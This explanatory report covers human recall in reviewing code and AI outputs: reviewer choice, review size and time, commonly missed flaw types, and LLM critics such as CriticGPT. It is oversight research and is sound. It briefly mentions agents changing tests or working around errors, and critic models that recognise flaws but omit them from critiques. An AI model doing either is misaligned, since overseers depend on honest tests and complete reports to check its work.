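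The 54% is the share of approved changes that contained bugs, whereas recall is the share of flaws that reviewers catch. Even if the 54% were perfectly accurate, it would not give a miss rate, because it leaves out everything the reviewers caught. Suppose 100 changes go through review and 54 come out with one bug each. If those were the only bugs, the reviewers found none and their recall was 0%. If every change had instead arrived with five bugs, the reviewers found 446 of the 500 and their recall was 89%. The Mozilla statistic would be 54% in both cases. Earlier work that Kononenko and colleagues cite put the share of buggy changes anywhere from 10% to 74%, depending on the project.

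### Years of experience and knowledge of the code

"Experience" can mean years in the profession, number of reviews done, or familiarity with the code under review. These often go together, but they predict different things.

The test with seven vulnerabilities is the most direct evidence on general experience, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or more effective on it. But seven vulnerabilities are too few to measure one person's recall precisely. A developer who finds three of them has a measured recall of 43%, with a 95% interval from 16% to 75%. With such noisy scores and only thirty people, the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit of experience. The result suggests that years of experience are a poor way to rank individuals, but it doesn't show that beginners review as well as veterans.

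In the Mozilla data, experience is the number of reviews a person has completed. More experienced reviewers approved fewer changes that later appeared buggy, both across the project and in each of the three large modules examined. The effect is small. If the model uses natural logarithms, as is usual, going from 10 completed reviews to 1,000 lowers the predicted chance of a buggy change by about six percentage points across the project. The models explained only 12–17% of the variation.

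Kononenko and colleagues also counted each person's reviews within the module concerned, which is a closer measure of how well they know the particular code. For Mozilla as a whole and for its largest module, this count overlapped so much with the other variables that they had to drop it. In Firefox for Android, more experience of the module was unexpectedly associated with more buggy changes, perhaps because the people who know a module best get its most difficult changes. The study therefore doesn't show which kind of experience helps.

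Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues looked more closely at knowledge of the code in *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality*. They studied six releases of Qt and of OpenStack, a cloud computing platform, and kept only modules in which every change had been reviewed. For each module, they measured the share of people involved who had done no more than 5% of the writing and no more than 5% of the reviewing there in the previous six months. Modules where this share was larger were more likely to have defects after release. The relationship was significant in five of the six releases, after controls for the module's size and how much it had changed.

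In all six releases, modules without later defects had more people who wrote little of the code but reviewed a lot of it. Between 13% and 58% of the people who would be classed as minor contributors by authorship alone were major reviewers. So people can know the code without having written it, and choosing reviewers only by authorship will overlook some of the best-informed ones.

However, the 5% threshold can count people who know a module well as near-strangers. If 25 people share the work equally, each does 4%, so all of them fall below the threshold. The share of near-strangers was so closely correlated with the number of contributors that Thongtanunam and colleagues left that number out of their models. Their result could therefore partly reflect the old finding that modules with many contributors have more defects, which provides little information about reviewers.

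Data from Chrome gives some support for choosing reviewers who know the code. Krutauz and colleagues counted the changes to each component that none of its major authors had written or approved. This count was significantly related to later defects in five of the six releases, making it the most consistent of their review measures. The reviewer's own record of writing or reviewing changes to the component was significant in only two. On balance, recent work on the code looks like a better basis for choosing reviewers than years of service. But the evidence for this concerns which modules later have defects, and none of these studies measured whether people who know the code find a larger share of its flaws.

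### Picking people to review model outputs

The most reliable way to choose reviewers is to test them on outputs of the kind they will review, with known flaws and some clean controls, because candidates with similar CVs can perform very differently. Seven flaws are too few to rank candidates. To tell a reviewer with 40% recall from one with 70% four times out of five, each needs to review outputs containing about 40 flaws. That may take days, so it makes most sense for people who will do a lot of reviewing. A quicker check is to count the serious flaws they reported in past critiques that proved real, ignoring the total number of comments.

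If no test is possible, the next best guide is a reviewer's knowledge of the surrounding work. When an agent changes part of a program, someone who has recently written or reviewed that part is likely to be a better reviewer than a more senior programmer who has never seen it. For a data analysis, the best choice is probably someone who has used the same dataset. This advice rests on studies of human authors, and it may get harder to follow. If agents write most of a module, people will get to know it mainly by reviewing it. That is a reason to give each part of a project a few regular reviewers instead of passing every output to whoever is free.

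Sending everything to the best reviewer would be a mistake, however. In all four of the Mozilla datasets, people with more reviews waiting were more likely to approve buggy changes. The difference was modest, about four percentage points between an empty queue and one with ten requests, but agents can fill a queue much faster than Mozilla's programmers did in 2013.

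## Setting the size and length of a review

Even a good reviewer will miss more if the output is too long or the time too short. The usual advice is to review at most 200 to 400 lines of code at once, at less than about 500 lines an hour, for no more than 60 to 90 minutes. These limits come largely from one study at Cisco Systems, and the evidence for them doesn't justify such precise numbers.

### The Cisco study

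For ten months ending in May 2006, 50 developers of Cisco's MeetingPlace teleconferencing software reviewed every change before it entered the shared code. SmartBear, which sells the review tool they used, ran the study. According to its article on the website CM Crossroads, the data covered 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines of code. The average review therefore covered 1,280 lines, more than three times the maximum SmartBear later recommended.

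The tool logged the lines under review, the hours people spent and the defects they recorded. SmartBear measured a review's effectiveness by its defect density, the number of defects found per 1,000 lines. Density dropped sharply when a review covered more than 200 lines, and it was also lower when people read faster. SmartBear therefore set an absolute maximum of 400 lines and a top speed of 400 to 500 lines an hour.

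The time limit has a weaker basis. SmartBear reasoned that if reviewers should cover no more than 400 lines, and go no faster than 400 lines an hour, they should review for no more than an hour. It added that performance generally starts to drop after 60 to 90 minutes of concentrated effort. That may well be true, but the article gives no data on whether Cisco's reviewers found fewer defects as a session went on.

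### Why defect density isn't recall

Nobody knew how many defects Cisco's code contained, so SmartBear couldn't calculate recall. Density instead divides the number of defects found by the length of the code. Suppose a 100-line change contains 5 defects, a 1,000-line change contains 20, and a reviewer finds 60% of the defects in each. They find 3 defects in the small change and 12 in the large one, so density falls from 30 to 12 per 1,000 lines while recall stays the same. This happens whenever large changes have fewer defects per line, which is plausible because they often include moved or renamed code.

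Reading speed raises the same difficulty. SmartBear's summary gives around 15 defects an hour as the expected rate for reviewers. At that rate, someone reading 300 lines an hour would find 50 defects per 1,000 lines, and someone reading 1,000 lines an hour would find 15. The faster reader missed more if both had equally buggy code, but may have caught just as large a share of the bugs if they were skimming simple code with few of them.

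In the article, SmartBear treats low defect density as a sign of poor reviewing when changes were large, but as a sign of good code when authors had annotated their changes before the review. About 15% of the reviews had such annotations, and these reviews turned up hardly any defects. SmartBear read a sample of 300 of them, saw that reviewers were still arguing with the authors' notes, and concluded that the authors had fixed their own mistakes while writing the notes.

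SmartBear's *Best Practices for Code Review* goes further, claiming that spending 60 to 90 minutes on 200 to 400 lines should uncover 70–90% of the defects. This is a claim about recall, which can't be inferred from defect density. The claimed range is also well above the 53% that individual engineers averaged in the 308 industrial inspections.

### Recall on small and large changes

A controlled experiment gives better evidence that size matters. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 people, nearly all professional developers, review one small and two larger changes to a text editor. The researchers had added defects to the few already there, so they could calculate recall. The last column of the table gives their results in SmartBear's measure.

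| Change | Lines shown | Defects present | Recall | Defects found per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small feature | 31 | 3 | 59% | 57 |
| Larger search feature | 233 | 10 | 35% | 15 |
| Larger reorganisation, with much moved code | 490 | 9 | 35% | 6 |

Density can be misleading. People found the same share of the defects in the two larger changes, the reorganisation and the search feature, even though density was less than half as high for the reorganisation.

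Recall was lower for the larger changes than for the small one. This may be partly because the larger changes contained harder defects, so the researchers also compared defects of a single kind, two swapped arguments in a call. Reviewers found the one in the small change 76% of the time and the two in the reorganisation 32–40% of the time. However, the small change always came first, and the test included only one, so something other than its size could have made it easier.

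Reviewers missed about two-thirds of the defects in the search feature, even though it was well within the 400-line limit. A team that keeps to the limit shouldn't assume that its reviewers are finding most of the defects. Reviewers went through the reorganisation at about 1,230 lines an hour. SmartBear says a reviewer going that fast probably isn't looking at the code at all, but these reviewers still found a third of the defects, presumably because moved code is quick to read.

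### Time spent reading

Large reviews may go badly mainly because people don't give them enough time. Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues analysed 340 reviews of specifications, designs and code at a Lucent site in Nuremberg (*Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting*, 1999). They asked whether the number of defects found depended more on document size or on preparation effort, meaning the total hours reviewers spent reading the document before they met.

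Preparation effort predicted the number of defects found better than size did for all three kinds of document. In code reviews, an increase of one standard deviation in effort went with an increase of 0.56 standard deviations in defects found, all on logarithmic scales. For size, the figure was 0.13, which wasn't statistically significant. Size was only weakly related to effort, with a coefficient of 0.29. Reviewers therefore didn't spend much more time on long programs than on short ones, and each line of a long program got less attention. The median code review covered 1,450 lines, not counting comments.

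A later paper, *Systematic Improvement of Technical Reviews in Large-Scale Systems Development*, gives some support to this reading. It cites an analysis that attributed 66% of the defects examined to review deficiencies, including missing or incomplete reviews and inadequate preparation.

Like the Cisco study, the Lucent analysis counted the defects found rather than the share found. More defects could also have made the reviews longer, since a document full of mistakes takes longer to read and annotate. Baum and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because everyone looked for the same defects. Review time was the strongest predictor of how many a person found, but the association was modest. Ten more minutes over the three reviews went with about 0.7 more defects found out of 22. This doesn't prove that scheduling more time would raise recall, because the people who chose to read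 for longer may have been more conscientious.

Extra hours also seem to bring diminishing returns. At Lucent, the number of defects found rose more slowly than effort, and effort rose more slowly than the size of the material under review. Laitenberger and colleagues attribute the slower rise in effort to fatigue because, from what they knew of the site, a cap on the number of reviewers didn't explain it. But they didn't measure fatigue, and they mention deadlines as another reason people stop preparing.

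### File position and working memory

Reviewers don't spread their attention evenly within a review either. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, and Bacchelli (2022) reports that people start with the first file listed in more than half of reviews. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested whether a file's position affects what reviewers find in it. They gave 106 participants a change of five short files with one bug in the first file and a different bug in the last, and swapped the two bugs for about half of the participants.

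| Bug | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Condition that omits a boundary case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" statement | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the difference for the boundary case was statistically significant. The odds of finding that bug were 64% lower when it was in the last file. Later work sometimes misreports this as bugs in general being 64% more likely to be found in the first file, but the figure is a reduction in odds and applies to only one of the two bugs. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. The five files totaled roughly 250 lines, so position can matter even in a review that meets the usual size limit.

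It is less clear whether a file's position matters as much in everyday work. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 pull requests in *Does Order Matter?* and found that each additional file lowered the odds of any given file receiving a comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would cut those odds by 60%. Developers later changed 56.7% of files in first position as part of a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of files in thirtieth position. But a file can be part of a bug fix even if its reviewers missed nothing. Since more than half of all files count as buggy, the measure probably reflects how often people work on a file as much as how well it was reviewed. By the same measure, pull requests of around ten files did better than very small ones, which is a reason to doubt that smaller is always safer but not a good basis for a ten-file rule.

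The effects of size and position might occur because reviewers run out of working memory, the limited store people use to keep several things in mind at once. Baum and colleagues measured working memory in 45 of their participants by having them remember letters while doing arithmetic. People with higher scores found somewhat more of the defects that require combining information from different parts of the code (rank correlation 0.24), but the correlation was practically zero for other defects. If overloaded memory were the main problem with large changes, the increase in size should have affected people with low scores most, but the researchers found no significant sign of this.

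They also tested whether showing related pieces of a change next to each other helps reviewers. Reviewers found a median of 10.1 defects an hour with the better orders and 7.0 with the worse ones, but the difference could easily be chance because results varied so much between people. Grouping related pieces is still a sensible default, because it takes little effort and most participants found the worse order more complicated.

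### Fatigue and rare flaws

None of these studies randomly assigned people to review for a longer or shorter time, which would be the most direct test of fatigue. In the file-position experiment, people may have grown tired by the last file, or they may have decided they had done enough.

Baum and colleagues came closest to a direct test. Their participants reviewed the two larger changes one after the other, in random order. They spent 30 minutes on the first and found 3.7 defects, then spent 21 minutes on the second and found 3.0. Per hour of reading, they found slightly more defects in the second review, and they were no worse at spotting swapped arguments. So they seem to have found fewer defects because they stopped sooner rather than because they became less able to see them. The number of defects they found had almost no relation to how tired they said they felt beforehand or how many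 hours they had already worked that day.

This doesn't show that people can review for several hours without a break. The whole session took a median of 84 minutes, and 37 people gave up during the larger reviews, perhaps including the most tired. The 60-to-90-minute limit is still a reasonable precaution, but there is no good evidence that recall drops sharply beyond it.

The rarity of flaws may be a bigger problem than tiredness. In visual-search experiments, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, people miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare. This can happen without fatigue, since someone who seldom finds a target tends to stop looking sooner and to need stronger evidence that one is there. If the same holds for reviewing, tests with many flaws will overstate recall in everyday work. The changes in Baum and colleagues' experiment had between 18 and 97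 defects per 1,000 lines, and one participant remarked, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad". The researchers acknowledge that real changes usually contain fewer defects and suggest studying whether this matters. A team can guard against the problem by making most of its test outputs clean controls, or by occasionally adding an output with a known flaw to the normal queue and removing the flaw before anyone uses the output.

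### Reading times for model outputs

The limits on reading speed are most useful for checking whether a planned review is possible. The table applies them to three invented outputs. One is an agent log with 300 steps of 40 lines each.

| Output | Lines | Time at 500 lines an hour | Time at 1,000 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest pull request | 300 | 36 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Large AI-written pull request | 2,000 | 4 hours | 2 hours |
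| Log of a long agent task | 12,000 | 24 hours | 12 hours |

These speeds are for code, and much of a log may be repetitive output that people can safely skim. Still, a reviewer who has one hour for this log can read only about 4% of it carefully. If the reviewer picks passages at random and finds half the flaws in them, overall recall is about 2%. The reviewer will almost always miss a mistake that is visible only when several distant steps are read together.

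For a human reviewing an agent's work, choosing which parts to read matters more than reading them carefully. Sensible places to start are the steps where the agent changed a test, worked around an error or chose between methods. Having the agent stop at intermediate points is better still, because someone can then check a few hundred lines before later work depends on them.

Splitting the 2,000-line pull request into five makes each review more manageable, but the reviews still take four hours in total. Splitting can also hide defects that involve more than one piece, so the pieces should be as self-contained as possible. A reviewer who receives ten 300-line pull requests a day needs six hours just to read them at 500 lines an hour. If nobody has six hours, the team has to submit less code, add reviewers or accept that some of the code will go unread.

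### How fast people approve AI-written changes

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that developers merge agent-written pull requests several times faster than human-written ones. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), merged pull requests that people with no ownership of the code had made with AI closed in an average of 0.18 days, or about four hours.

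Neither figure shows how fast anyone reads, because a pull request merged after four hours may have been read for four hours, for five minutes after a long wait, or not at all. In *On Autopilot?*, most of the pull requests that people made with AI closed without any explicit review. When there is a review, a person may not have taken part. AI is often the only reviewer of agent-written pull requests. Duma and colleagues found that in projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, AI was also the only reviewer for 53% of the human-written ones that were reviewed.

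Some evidence suggests that people become more lenient with practice. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people in *Habituation at the Gate*, each of whom reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests during seven months of 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% from people's earliest reviews to their latest. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects didn't rise over those months, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

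The researchers interpret this as habituation, though they acknowledge that the agents may have improved. The drop in comments fits either explanation, because people also have less to say about better code. The median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This probably reflects longer queues, but nobody recorded how long reviewers spent reading.

Agarwal and colleagues found a seemingly opposite trend. The share of merged agent-written pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human-written rate of about 14% by early 2026. The two results are compatible because more changes can get a human review while each review becomes more lenient. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that some of their comparisons reverse depending on whether the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*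 (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code, which is some evidence against haste.

A team can easily collect the figure that these studies lack by having its review tool log how long each file is on screen. The tools in both the file-position and working-memory experiments already recorded what reviewers did as they read. With that log, the team could easily spot an approval of 2,000 lines after three minutes. A long time doesn't prove that the review was careful, though, because a file can be on screen without anyone reading it.

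## Kinds of flaw that human reviewers miss

Reviewers find some kinds of flaw much more often than others, even when they have plenty of time. Their comments show only the flaws they notice, but researchers can find out what they miss by testing them on work with known flaws.

### What reviewers comment on

Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, observed nine code reviews at a company that makes engineering software and collected the findings of 23 student reviews. They separated functional defects, which can make a program fail when it runs, from maintainability problems, which make code harder to understand or change. Excluding false alarms, 77% of the company's findings and 85% of the students' were maintainability problems. Typical examples were uninformative names and functions that belonged elsewhere in the program. *Modern Code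 Reviews in Open-source Projects* reports a similar split, 75% maintainability and 25% functional, among more than 1,400 changes to reviewed code in two projects.

These proportions depend partly on earlier testing and on what counts as a flaw. The company's programmers ran quick tests before the review, which presumably removed some functional defects. Mäntylä and Lassenius also counted every departure from good quality that the review team agreed on, while many earlier studies had ignored maintainability.

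*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports that only about 15% of review comments at Microsoft indicate a possible defect, while at least half concern maintainability. But these shares can't support the paper's title, because they don't measure how many defects reviewers miss. Suppose two reviewers each write 20 comments, three of which identify real defects, so both have a share of 15%. If the first reviewed code with four defects and the second reviewed code with 30, the first found 75% of the defects and the second found 10%. Either reviewer could raise the share to 100% by dropping the 17 comments about things like names and layout, without finding any more defects.

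The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* makes the same objection and adds that, with four comments per review, more than half of all reviews would include a comment about a defect. If the comments were independent, the figure would be 48% (1 − 0.85⁴), which is still too high to support the claim that code reviews don't find bugs.

Comments on maintainability are useful if people will keep working on the code. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment in which adding a feature took 28% longer in the worse-structured of two equivalent programs. Such comments are of little use for a script that an agent writes, runs once and discards. It makes sense to tell its reviewer to ignore style and focus on whether the result is right.

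### Flaws with and without a familiar attack

For the 2021 paper *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues had 146 people, most of them software developers, review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' vacations. Each participant saw one of two versions, neither of which checked user input. One put users' text straight into a database command, which allows SQL injection. The other let employees buy extra vacation days without rejecting negative numbers, so an employee who "bought" minus five days would receive money.

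In the first review, 52 of 80 participants (65%) found the SQL injection, but only 14 of 66 (21%) found the unchecked number. The detection rate was about three times as high for the injection. The paper describes the injection as seven times more likely to be found, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

The two flaws have the same root cause and similar fixes. Braz and colleagues attribute the difference in detection to textbooks, which teach SQL injection with a standard attack, whereas reviewers have to come up with the negative-number attack themselves. Participants' explanations fit this. Among those who found the injection, the most frequent explanation was that it was common and easy to notice, and one reported thinking of injection at the sight of any database command. The injection may also be easier to find because reviewers can see the suspicious command, whereas with the other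 flaw they have to notice that a check is missing. The experiment included only one flaw of each kind, so it can't separate these explanations.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why participants missed the vulnerability. Both versions also contained an ordinary bug, which 76 participants found, and finding it wasn't significantly related to finding the vulnerability.

The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who thought they had missed it look again. Of the 28 people who had missed the injection, 13 now found it, compared with only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number. Eight people said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. Nobody got a second look without the warning, so some of the improvement may have come from rereading the code.

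### Not looking and not knowing

A later experiment, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), avoided this problem by randomly assigning 150 participants to different instructions before a single review. They reviewed a 160-line change that handled user registration. If a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's account details to a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that is vulnerable to attack.

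One group received no special instructions, and the other three were told to look for security problems. Of those three, one also received a general checklist of 22 questions, and another received a checklist of seven questions tailored to the change. Both checklists covered the two vulnerabilities.

| Instructions | Found the log leak | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
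| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Same, with general checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Same, with tailored checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Simply asking reviewers to look for security problems made a large difference. One participant who wasn't asked admitted to "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". Most review comments are also about structure, readability and architecture.

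The checklists had no significant benefit, much like those in the 308 industrial inspections. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and a few people ignored the checklist or read it only after reviewing. But a checklist also can't help someone much if they lack the relevant knowledge. One participant with a checklist considered MD5 and decided it was a good choice.

People can therefore miss a flaw because they aren't looking for it or because they wouldn't recognise it. The two experiments give a rough estimate of how much a prompt can help with each flaw. For the 2022 flaws, the table compares the group given no instructions with the group given only the security instruction.

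| Flaw | Found without a prompt | Extra found with a prompt | Still missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 65% | 16% | 19% |
| Unchecked negative number | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Account details in a log | 3% | 43% | 54% |
| Use of MD5 | 21% | 40% | 39% |

Of the people in the last column who missed the log leak despite the security instruction, six said they had overlooked it and four said they lacked the knowledge or experience. Still, prompting reviewers helped much more with the log leak than with the unchecked number.

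Reviewers' own explanations are a poor guide to which remedy they need. Among reviewers given no security instruction, those who missed MD5 mostly blamed a lack of knowledge (ten mentions) rather than concentrating on something else (five). But reviewers were assigned to groups at random, and 61% of those asked to look for security problems found it. About half of the uninstructed reviewers who missed it would therefore probably have found it if they had been asked to look for security problems.

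People also overstate what they check. Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, surveyed 182 people with experience of code review. When asked what they look for, only nine mentioned security. When asked about security directly, 111 said they always consider it. To find out whether reviewers check for a kind of flaw, it is better to ask an open question than to name the flaw, and better still to insert an example and see who finds it.

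Neither experiment provides much evidence about whether telling reviewers to look for one kind of flaw makes them miss others. The 2022 code had no ordinary bugs for security-minded reviewers to miss. In the 2021 experiment, nobody reported the ordinary bug for the first time after the security warning, but the only reviewers who could have done so had already missed it once.

### Comments from earlier reviewers

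Reviewers can also prompt each other, because most review tools show earlier comments. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested whether seeing these comments helps or distracts reviewers. They expected a comment about one kind of bug to lead reviewers to find more bugs of that kind but overlook others.

One of the two code changes that participants reviewed in one study contained three bugs. Two would crash a function if it received "null", Java's marker for a missing value, and the third produced a wrong result. Of the 21 participants who saw a comment pointing out one of the null bugs, 13 (62%) found the other, compared with 2 of the 17 (12%) who saw no comment. People who missed it often said they don't usually check for null because they assume the function will receive a proper value.

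The second change had an existing comment about a kind of bug that reviewers normally look for, and this comment made no significant difference. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments remind people of things they would otherwise neglect. Their results fit the security experiments well, although the null-bug result comes from just 38 people.

Spadini and colleagues found no significant evidence of distraction either. Of the 21 people who saw the comment, 14 (67%) found the wrong-result bug in the first change, compared with 14 of the 17 (82%) who didn't see it. But with groups this small, the true effect of seeing the comment could be anything from a loss of about 40 percentage points to a modest gain. They take their findings as support for letting reviewers see each other's comments, which seems a little too confident.

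A comment can remind people of a neglected kind of bug only if an earlier reviewer has found an example, and 15 of the 17 people without a comment missed this one. Putting an example in the review instructions is safer than relying on a comment.

### Security weaknesses in OpenSSL and PHP

Experiments cover only the few flaws that researchers choose. *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2023) looks for the kinds of flaw that reviewers neglect in two real projects: OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and the programming language PHP. It compares the security concerns that reviewers raised with the vulnerabilities that were publicly reported over the same years.

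Memory-buffer errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for some data, were involved in 21% of OpenSSL's known vulnerabilities and 29% of PHP's, but only 4% and 3% of the concerns that reviewers raised. Errors in managing resources such as memory were involved in 21% of the vulnerabilities in OpenSSL and 17% in PHP, but none of the concerns in OpenSSL and 6% in PHP. Reviewers in the sample never raised numeric errors, although some of the known vulnerabilities involved them. Authentication errors were the most common concern in both projects but rare among the vulnerabilities.

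As with Microsoft's 15%, we can't tell from the shares how many errors of each kind reached the reviewers. Reviewers may be good at catching authentication errors and poor at catching memory errors, but programmers may also make more memory errors, or outsiders may have better tools for finding them.

The sample of concerns was also incomplete. There were 135,560 comments, so Charoenwet and colleagues used software to pick out those whose wording most resembled official descriptions of security weaknesses. They read 6,146 and found 330 that raised genuine concerns. They then checked 800 of the remaining comments and found five more, a rate they considered insignificant. But at that rate, the unread comments would contain about 800 concerns, more than twice as many as the researchers found. If reviewers tend to discuss memory errors in words unlike the official descriptions, the gap could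 be smaller than it appears.

A more solid finding is that reviewers can identify a flaw without getting it fixed. In 23 of 309 cases (7%), people disagreed about how to handle a security concern and the change was merged without a visible fix. If the concerns were valid, a recall score would count these cases as successes even though the flaws would still be in the software. A review process also needs someone to decide what happens to each finding.

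Charoenwet and colleagues suggest turning the list of weaknesses into a checklist and cite the 2022 experiment as evidence that checklists help. But in that experiment, a checklist had no significant benefit over just asking people to look for security problems. A short instruction naming the project's most common past vulnerabilities would be an easier first step.

### Errors in prose and proofs

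Reviewers of prose can also miss a false statement because it sounds as good as a true one. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write answers in more and less assertive styles and asked people to mark the errors. The raters were more likely to miss factual errors when the answer was assertive. The researchers also found that overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy, and they reported preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. If so, this training could make factual errors harder for people to notice without making them less frequent.

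The raters had been asked to mark errors, so this problem differs somewhat from failing to look. A confident tone probably makes a claim seem less in need of checking. People may also defer to an answer because a model gave it, whatever its tone. A sensible precaution is to have the reviewer list the factual claims an answer depends on and check each against a source, though the paper didn't test this.

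Expert readers also miss errors in mathematical proofs. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. The theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry, and its human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, took 24 days to translate the proof into a form that software can verify step by step. Axiom Math reported that this work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

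This shows that expert readers can miss mistakes in a proof whose conclusion is correct. We can't calculate mathematicians' recall from it, because nobody knows how many errors they caught before publication. Mathematicians reading a long proof may skip a step if they are confident they could fill it in, so they can easily miss a small mistake there. Proof-checking software requires a justification for every step.

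Most model outputs can't be formalised like this because their claims aren't precise enough. Even for a theorem, a person has to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim. But parts of an ordinary report may be checkable in a similar way. If an agent's analysis contains 40 calculated figures, rerunning the calculations is likely to be more reliable than asking someone to read the figures carefully.

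### Finding the right remedy

When reviewers keep missing a kind of flaw, a team can find out why by randomly splitting them into two groups that review the same outputs. The team gives one group the usual instructions and asks the other to look for that kind of flaw. If the second group does much better, the team should change the instructions. If both groups do badly, the team probably needs reviewers with different knowledge, or a check that doesn't depend on people noticing the flaw. The test outputs should also contain other kinds of flaw, to show whether asking reviewers to look for one kind makes them overlook the others.

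| Kind of flaw | Evidence | Likely cause | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 65% found it | Not thinking about security | A warning and a second look raised the total to 81% |
| Unchecked negative number | 21% found it | No familiar attack, and nothing visible to notice | A warning and a second look raised the total to only 32% |
| Account details in a log | 3% found it | Not thinking about security | Asking for security problems: 46% |
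| Outdated password algorithm | 21% found it | Not looking, or not knowing that it is weak | Asking for security problems: 61% |
| Missing check for "null" | 12% found it | Assuming that the input is valid | A comment on a similar bug: 62% |
| Memory and resource errors | Common among known vulnerabilities, rare among reviewers' concerns | Unclear | Not tested |
| Factual errors in assertive prose | Raters overlooked more of them | Confident tone | Not tested |
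| Small errors in long proofs | Formalization exposed errors in published arguments | Readers may skip steps they think they could fill in | Checking every step by computer |

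## Setting up an LLM critic and measuring how much it finds

A language model can read a 2,000-line change in a few minutes, so an LLM critic could cover much of the code that nobody has time to read. But in tests published in the second half of 2026, critics' recall on code ranged from under 1% to roughly 80%. Much of that range comes from differences in how people set up and scored the critics.

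### From summaries to CriticGPT

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to write critiques of summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. The researchers also found signs that models could recognise flaws they did not state. A model might judge a summary to be bad when asked directly, but leave the reason out of its critique. A different prompt or more training may therefore bring out flaws that are missing from a critique.

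McAleese and colleagues built on this work with CriticGPT, using larger models, real ChatGPT answers and reinforcement learning from human ratings. Most of the training data came from bugs that contractors inserted:

1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT so that it contains a subtle bug, and explains the bug as if reviewing someone else's work.
2. The contractor tries an existing LLM critic on the altered code. The critic should miss the bug in at least one of three attempts.
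3. The contractor compares three critiques by models with a fourth made from the contractor's own explanation. Each gets a score from 1 to 7 for several qualities, including whether it caught the bug.
4. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the contractors' overall ratings.
5. Reinforcement learning pushes the critic towards critiques that the reward model scores highly.

The researchers didn't strictly enforce the one-in-three rule, but it still made the bugs noticeably harder for both them and the models to find.

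Inserting a bug gives raters something definite to check. Contractors who compared critiques of unaltered code agreed with each other less, and critics trained only on those comparisons did far worse in automated tests. Contractors also tended to overrate their own critiques, so a team that copies this method should have people rate only critiques they didn't write when it measures the results.

From a rough extrapolation, the researchers estimate that ChatGPT without this training would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to catch as many of the inserted bugs as CriticGPT did.

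### Searching for longer critiques

After reinforcement learning, CriticGPT made few false claims but also found fewer real problems than McAleese and colleagues wanted, so they added a search that can produce longer critiques.

The search program makes CriticGPT begin by quoting a passage from the answer, then samples four ways to continue. It keeps the two continuations that the reward model scores highest, makes each of them quote another passage, and samples four more continuations of each. After four rounds it has 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques. It picks the one with the highest value of

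$$r + \lambda h$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $h$ is the number of quoted passages and $\lambda$ is a bonus for each passage.

Suppose a critique with two passages scores 1.0 and one with five passages scores 0.7. With a bonus of 0.05 per passage, the totals are 1.10 and 0.95, so the short critique scores higher. With a bonus of 0.2, the totals are 1.40 and 1.70, so the long one does. A team can change how much the critic reports by changing the bonus, without retraining the critic. The researchers tried four bonuses, which gave critiques of two to five passages on average, and used an average of four as their standard setting.

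Longer critiques also contain more false claims, and McAleese and colleagues didn't know which length would produce the best training data. Finding out would have meant collecting data and training a model separately for each setting, which was too expensive.

### CriticGPT and human reviewers

Contractors also wrote critiques for comparison. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and took a median of about 50 minutes per task. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did.

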